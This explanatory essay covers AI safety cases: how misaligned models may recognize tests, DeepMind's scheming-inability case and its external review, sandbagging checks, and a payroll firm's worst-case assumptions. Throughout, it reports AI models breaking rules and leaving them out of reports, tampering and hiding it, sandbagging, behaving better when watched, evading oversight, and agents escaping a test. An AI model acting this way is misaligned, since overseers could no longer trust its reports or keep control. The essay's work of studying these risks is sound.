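Passing a test cuts the credence that the model is an opponent by nearly four-fifths if the model does not recognize the test, but is no evidence if the model is certain to recognize it.

Running more tests of the same kind may not help. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that a misaligned model would recognize every such test. Then even an unlimited number of passes can't bring the credence that the model is misaligned below 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.90), or about 0.091. The developers would have to make the test look like ordinary work or get evidence elsewhere. Otherwise they would underestimate how often training goes wrong, the rate Pope's argument relies on.

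Recognizing a test isn't a sign of bad intentions, since even an honest employee may drive more carefully when the boss is in the car. Recognizing a test can also make a model's behaviour look worse. A model that takes a murder plot for fiction may play along, and a model that thinks it is attacking a simulated network may attack a real one, as happened in the four incidents. So a dramatic failure in an unrealistic test is weaker evidence too. A high cheating rate on everyday tasks is harder to explain away, because a model trying to look safe would have had good reason not to cheat.

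How much suspecting a test changes behaviour varies between models. Upstox, citing Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, says that it had a "moderate effect" on that model and generally made it more compliant. Anthropic doesn't think this is hiding important problems, because it also studies what happens inside the model and how the model behaves in trial deployments. This is reasonable, since evidence from real use doesn't depend on fooling the model. Such evidence is less helpful for rare situations, such as a chance to disable the company's monitoring, which may not come up in a trial.

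### Which assumptions have earned their place

Suppose the payroll firm wants an AI agent to correct errors in its clients' timesheets, and its engineers have to add the agent to their threat model. They have good evidence that the agent will sometimes break a rule to get a job done. This may be rare with a well-behaved model, but the agent will do a great many jobs. They also have good evidence that its report may leave out the broken rule, and decent evidence that a second agent that sees its work may copy its mistakes. They should also expect the agent to behave somewhat better in an obvious trial than in ordinary use, when nobody is watching. The engineers can assume all of this without thinking that the agent is against them.

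It is a separate assumption that the agent has a lasting aim of its own and will work against the firm for months to achieve it. Anthropic uses a threat model of this general kind, in which a model with access to an organization's systems exploits or tampers with them in a way that makes serious harm more likely later, for instance by altering the results of safety research. Researchers have seen models tamper with things and hide it, but they haven't found a lasting purpose connecting such acts in a released model. Still, the experimental model shows one way that training could produce something similar. The assumption is therefore better supported than the fear of a backdoor in every processor, and the evidence is enough to justify precautions if the possible harm is large, but not to conclude that present models are opponents.

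The claim that today's models are all secretly planning to seize power, and hiding it perfectly, is only a possibility. Like the claim that a firm's entire staff are spies, it leaves nothing for a search to find, so believing it requires another kind of evidence. It is easier to take seriously the claim that some future model will have such plans, because a more capable model could do things that would be pointless for a present one to attempt. For the same reason, good behaviour by present models is limited evidence against that claim.

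All of this evidence also goes out of date quickly. The payroll firm's ciphers may last for decades, but its supplier may replace the agent within months, and Gray Swan's figures show how much one model can differ from another. If the engineers relied on a low cheating rate to justify giving the agent access to bank details, they will need to measure the new model's rate before giving it the same access.

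## Worst-case assumptions in AI safety cases

Before the payroll firm lets an AI agent near its clients' bank details, it could ask the supplier for a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and makers of cars and military aircraft now write them too. AI developers have also begun to use them. Google DeepMind (2025) says that it reviews safety cases before launching models that have reached certain dangerous levels of ability. It is extending these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that are very good at AI research.

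### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the timesheet agent can't change anyone's bank details". Evidence is something people can inspect, such as a list of the accounts with access to the bank-details database. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Here it might be that nobody can change the details without an account on that database, that the agent has no such account, and that it can't use anyone else's.

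The argument linking evidence to claims is the easiest part of a safety case to leave out. Feakins and colleagues criticize one published sketch for attaching evidence directly to the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. Readers can see that the model failed some tests, but have to guess why those failures mean it poses no such risk.

Reviewers look for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument. If the access list dates from March and an administrator created new accounts in April, the firm's evidence has a defeater. The firm can answer it with a newer list, weaken the claim, or record the doubt and say how much risk it leaves. A general worry that the agent might be dangerous in some way nobody has thought of isn't a defeater, because it gives the firm nothing to check.

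### What "even if" does

The best-known safety case for an AI model comes from Google DeepMind. Its main claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", so its worst-case assumption is that the model is misaligned.

Let *m* be the probability that the model is misaligned, *h* the chance that it causes severe harm if it is, and *a* the chance that it causes severe harm if it isn't. The total risk is

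*mh* + (1 − *m*)*a*.

Developers have no good way to measure *m*, since a misaligned model may recognize their tests and pass them. But if they can show that *h* is at most one in 1,000, misalignment adds at most one in 1,000 to the risk, even if *m* is 1. Someone who thinks that *m* is 0.05 will put this part of the risk at one in 20,000 at most. The optimist and the pessimist can both accept the case, because it assumes misalignment only for the purpose of one decision, as the payroll engineers assume an intruder on the mail server, and doesn't claim that the model is misaligned.

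The premise says nothing about *a*, the harm that a well-meaning model might do by mistake.

It also needs limits. If a misaligned model could do anything at all, *h* would be 1 and there would be no case to make, just as engineers can't defend a network in which the attacker controls every component. So the developer has to say what the model can't do and produce evidence for it. DeepMind's evidence is about the model's abilities. (Developers also restrict and monitor their models on the same premise.)

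### DeepMind's argument

Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the case in 2025. It concerns scheming, in which a model covertly and strategically pursues aims that its developers don't share. A scheming model might sabotage code, sabotage research, or steer the company's decisions. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) summarizes the reasoning, which goes roughly as follows:

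1. To cause severe harm in any of these ways, a model needs situational awareness, the ability to work out and use relevant details of its setting. It also needs stealth, the ability to get around oversight. Basic awareness would be enough, but its stealth would have to match that of the most skilled humans.
2. Tests show that the model lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. So the model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, even if it were misaligned.

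The high standard for stealth comes from a comparison with employees. Phuong and colleagues argue that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill.

In one awareness test, the model gets a task that needs a long answer, but a settings file limits how much it can write at a time. To succeed, the model has to notice the limit and change the file. In one stealth test, the model works in customer support and can resolve more tickets by breaking the rules. A separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalizes them, so the model has to work out when it can cheat safely.

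In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro solved three of the eleven awareness challenges and one of the four stealth challenges, and DeepMind concluded that it lacked those abilities. Outside testers had found that the model showed a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. That would have been a serious problem for a safety case that relied on the model's honesty, but DeepMind could reply that a model this poor at stealth and awareness was very unlikely to do severe harm. However, the results are now a year old, and Google has since released newer models.

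### The outside review

In April 2026 a team of six published a review of the case as it applied to an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), each member worked on it about one day a week for three months. DeepMind clarified its headline claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft, but the team otherwise relied on public documents.

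The reviewers first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts, so that nobody would adopt a colleague's opinion. Then they checked the logic, wrote their own description of the system in use, worked out ways it could cause harm, and weighed the test results. Finally, they wrote three counter-cases, structured arguments that the original case doesn't support its conclusion. They set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to offset the bias of authors who would like it to be safe.

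The reviewers praised DeepMind for stating its argument clearly and publishing its tests. They couldn't tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on a deployment or had meant it only as research. This uncertainty affects how harsh their verdict should sound, since they judged the case by the standards for a deployment decision.

Their first defeater is that the headline claim is wider than the argument. The argument is about scheming, but the headline rules out severe harm of any kind, including harm by mistake. The reviewers point to the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which a faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone deceiving anybody. They also mention Knight Capital, a trading firm whose faulty software sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes in 2012 and lost it over $460 million. (DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm", so the reviewers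 chose a threshold of more than $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. Knight Capital's loss doesn't reach it.)

These accidents weaken the comparison with employees, because a single bad change got through ordinary controls. A saboteur may not need to hide much if its work looks like an honest mistake, although the accidents don't show that a model could scheme without stealth.

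### An "or" that should be an "and"

The second step of DeepMind's argument is that the model lacks stealth *or* lacks awareness. If a model really needs both, this is enough, because lacking either one would stop it.

The reviewers doubt that a model needs both stealth and awareness. A model with stealth but no awareness might find the information it needs in its instructions. One with awareness but no stealth might persuade staff to relax their oversight, or might not need to hide if people supported what it was doing. If either can be enough, the developer has to show that the model has neither.

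Suppose the tests make a developer 80 per cent confident that the model lacks stealth and 80 per cent confident that it lacks awareness, and that the two judgements are independent. The developer can then be 1 − 0.2² = 96 per cent confident that the model lacks at least one of them, but only 0.8² = 64 per cent confident that it lacks both. Requiring the model to lack both instead of at least one therefore raises the remaining doubt from 4 to 36 per cent, with the same test results.

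The 96 per cent figure depends on the two judgements being independent. If all the doubt comes from one worry, for example that the model deliberately did badly on both sets of tests, then the model either lacks both abilities or has both. The developer's confidence is then 80 per cent, whether the claim is that the model lacks both abilities or that it lacks at least one.

The two defeaters are connected. If DeepMind limited its headline claim to harm through scheming, the "or" would be easier to defend, because scheming is covert and strategic almost by definition. A model that does damage because someone gave it the wrong password isn't scheming. But this wouldn't fully answer the reviewers, who also argue that tools, memory and instructions can supply some of the missing stealth and awareness, so a model that fails the tests on its own might be more capable as part of a larger system.

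### Eleven tests that may be three

The reviewers found that nine of the eleven awareness tests all require the model to realize that it can't finish without changing a settings file, so they count the eleven as about three distinct tests. Suppose a developer starts with a probability of 0.5 that a model has basic awareness, and assumes that an aware model would fail each test half the time and an unaware model would always fail. Failing eleven independent tests would lower that probability to about 0.0005, while failing three would lower it only to about 0.11.

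In one stealth test, models tried to sway people's decisions without arousing suspicion and succeeded between 35 and 56 per cent of the time. The reviewers count this as weak evidence against DeepMind's claim. Overall, they think the tests moderately support the narrow conclusion that Gemini 2.5 Pro can't reliably do these tasks, but only weakly support the broader conclusion that it lacks the abilities that would matter in real use.

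They recommend that DeepMind narrow its headline claim or add arguments about the other routes to harm, change the "or" to an "and", and test the whole system instead of mainly the model. They also want developers to state which decision a safety case is for, what evidence would overturn the case, and what changes to the model would invalidate it. The last is particularly important because awareness and planning make a model more useful, so a developer is likely to be improving the same abilities that it claims in its safety case are missing.

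### The safety engineers' complaint

In March 2026 Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, criticized the whole approach. They say that AI developers call a system safe because they couldn't find a problem when they were about to release it. Aircraft engineers test engines too, for example against bird strikes, but a plane is safe because of decisions its designers made from the beginning. An engineer could not show that a plane is safe just by reporting that the test planes hadn't crashed.

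Under one proposal, a safety case would cover a system's whole life. Developers would list the hazards before training, record what they did about each one, and keep the list up to date until they retire the model. For instance, to reduce the danger of a model helping with biological weapons, they might start by changing the training data.

This would improve DeepMind's case, which includes little about how the company trained the model. A record of careful decisions makes good tests more convincing but can't replace them. The comparison with aircraft is limited because engineers know why a wing holds, while nobody yet knows how to train a model in a way that guarantees it won't scheme. Feakins and colleagues themselves mention a training method that reportedly cut scheming from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent, and measuring that drop required testing the models.

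### A target from nowhere

The payroll firm is a customer, but DeepMind's safety case covers use inside Google. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues tried to use the case as a customer would. They invented a company, RobotCorp, which makes robots that work alongside people and wants a Gemini 2.5 agent to write some of the robots' software.

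DeepMind's safety case didn't fit RobotCorp because it relies on Google's oversight of the model, which customers don't receive. RobotCorp also wanted to avoid losses of more than $10 million, a hundredth of the $1 billion threshold that the April reviewers had used.

So the team drafted its own case. The headline claim was that the chance of the agent causing unacceptable harm over the next three months was less than one in 10,000. Unacceptable harm meant a loss above $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. They allotted one in 20,000 to harm involving human malice, one in 40,000 to mistakes and one in 40,000 to scheming, which adds up correctly:

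1/20,000 + 1/40,000 + 1/40,000 = 1/10,000.

But in their own list of defeaters, they noted that the one-in-10,000 target had no derivation, and that they hadn't said how confident anyone could be of meeting it. The smaller figures are fractions of that target, so they have no better basis. Scheming could also do harm through either the robots' software or RobotCorp's other systems, but the draft allows the software the entire one in 40,000, which leaves nothing for the other systems.

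This was an unfinished trial for an imaginary firm, with its gaps stated openly. A real company could easily make the same mistake, because a precise number looks calculated. RobotCorp might have started with how often its human programmers' code causes such harm, and required that the agent not increase that rate. It could also have checked the total risk if other companies adopted the same target. If 10,000 similar companies each ran exactly this risk, we should expect about one death or major loss every three months.

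### Who has to prove what

Developers have the model, the logs and the details of how people use it, so they can get most of the evidence more easily than anyone else. That is a good reason to give them the burden of persuasion. Another is that their model puts other people at risk.

Google DeepMind accepts some of this burden. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a level of stealth and awareness at which, without further precautions, the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". DeepMind therefore has to treat the danger as real when its evidence is inconclusive. Once a model reaches this level, the company commits to assessing the remaining risk regularly and adding safeguards if it finds the risk from internal use unacceptable. The framework requires a full safety case only at higher levels, which concern a model's ability to do AI research.

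The company also decides whether it has met the burden of proof. Under the framework, an internal body judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, weighing precautions against how much they would hinder innovation. Clifford's shipowner needed an independent inspector because he was judging his own ship, and AI developers need outside reviewers for the same reason.

A critic has the smaller burden of producing a specific defeater backed by some evidence or argument. The April reviewers met this burden by showing that DeepMind hadn't justified its claim that Gemini couldn't cause severe harm, without trying to show that it would. Suggesting that the model might be hiding unlimited abilities from every possible test would not have been enough, since a concern needs some minimum plausibility before a developer has to address it.

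### Could any developer succeed?

Developers may object that nobody could meet this burden. The April review partly supports them. The reviewers call the phrase "even if misaligned" untestable, and they fault DeepMind for not proving that the model wasn't sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), which no one can strictly prove. They also say that systems capable of severe harm usually need a failure probability of around one in a billion, and that no known method can show this just by testing a system from the outside. To support that figure with 95 per cent confidence, a developer would need about three billion independent trials without a failure. Imposing a burden that nobody can meet amounts to a ban, and people who want a ban should argue for it openly.

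Safety engineers don't normally ask for proof of zero risk, though. Feakins and colleagues describe how engineers remove the hazards they can, reduce the others, and record the risk that remains. A named duty holder then decides whether to accept it. British safety law uses the standard "as low as reasonably practicable", under which the duty holder may stop adding precautions when their cost would be grossly disproportionate to their benefit.

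This is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit reasoning. If "grossly disproportionate" means that a precaution costs more than *k* times the loss it prevents on average, the duty holder must take it whenever

*p* > *c* / (*krL*).

With *k* = 10, the threshold for the payroll firm's $20,000 barrier falls from 0.8 per cent to 0.08 per cent.

Feakins and colleagues suggest that this standard also helps with human extinction, where the loss seems infinite. But the standard still has the usual problem with infinite losses, so the duty holder would have to put a finite value on the loss or set a minimum probability.

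Evidence about sandbagging can also be good without being proof. Google DeepMind ran automated checks for it on Gemini 3 Pro and had people read transcripts. The company found places where the model indicated that it knew its surroundings were artificial, but no deliberate underperformance. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Gemini models sometimes recognize a test, and that this usually makes them behave more safely. How reassuring DeepMind's checks are depends on how much sandbagging they would catch. The company could measure that by training some models to underperform and counting how many the checks detect, much as the payroll firm has testers attempt 20 intrusions.

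If the evidence still falls short, the developer can make a smaller claim. An engineer who can't show that a bridge will hold 40 tonnes can post a limit of 10 tonnes. Similarly, when RobotCorp's team couldn't justify deploying the agent, they asked instead whether the company should pay for more safeguards and evidence.

The objection is wrong as a general rule, but it may be right about some uses of the strongest models. Barrett and colleagues expect that arguments from inability will probably stop working for the most capable systems, and they cite the OpenAI agents that escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face. A developer that can't show such a model is safe enough for some use has a reason to hold back from that use, but not to shift the burden of proof to its critics.

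### One assumption, written out

Barrett and colleagues use the term "useful assumption" for a premise that people accept without necessarily believing it. RobotCorp's draft, for example, assumes an agent that writes code at least as well as the company's best reviewer, knows exactly how the reviews work, and can spread an attack over many small changes. It also states that the agent can't alter the testing environment or the record of where each change came from.

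The payroll firm could write an entry like this for its timesheet agent (the figures are invented).

| Part of the entry | What the firm writes |
|---|---|
| Assumption | The agent has an aim of its own. It will redirect wages to serve that aim if it can, and will hide what it has done. |
| Scope | This version of the agent, with its present tools and permissions, correcting timesheets from 1 January to 31 March 2027. The firm uses the assumption only to decide what the agent may reach. |
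| Supporting evidence | Models from several developers have broken rules and misreported their work, and one experimental model hid its intentions. Nobody has found a lasting hostile aim in a released model. The engineers put the chance of such a theft this quarter at 0.5 per cent. |
| Limits | The agent knows the firm's procedures, and all its copies may work together. It can't break standard encryption, change its own permissions or alter the logs on a separate machine, and no administrator is helping it. |
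| Cost | The agent gets no access to bank details, so clerks make 900 corrections a quarter themselves. At ten minutes each and $30 an hour, this costs $4,500. |
| What would retire it | The entry lapses on 31 March unless the engineers renew it. They review it at once if the model, tools or permissions change. They drop it if the chance of theft falls below 0.1 per cent, or if the possible loss becomes small enough. |

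The 0.1 per cent is the chance of a theft above which the precaution saves more than it costs. If a theft would cost $5 million, and spending $4,500 to keep the agent away from bank details would prevent 90 per cent of that loss, the threshold is 4,500 / (0.9 × 5,000,000) = 0.001. The engineers' estimate is five times that. Anyone who disagrees with the entry can see which number to dispute.

Each limit needs its own evidence. The firm's testers could use the agent's account to try to change its permissions. If they succeed, the assumption is too mild, and the engineers have to strengthen the assumption or fix the fault.

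Other firms' records may not give the director enough reason to drop the assumption. About 3,000 independent deployments, each lasting a quarter, with no theft and with checks that would have caught one, would be good evidence that the chance of theft is below 0.1 per cent. But 3,000 firms using the same model aren't independent. If the model has a hidden aim, every copy has it, and they may all act on it only when the same kind of opportunity arises. The firm would probably do better to reduce the possible loss. If clients' banks checked every change of account with the employee before paying, and this brought the possible loss below $1 million, the precaution would no longer be worth $4,500 a quarter, even if the chance of theft stayed at 0.5 per cent.
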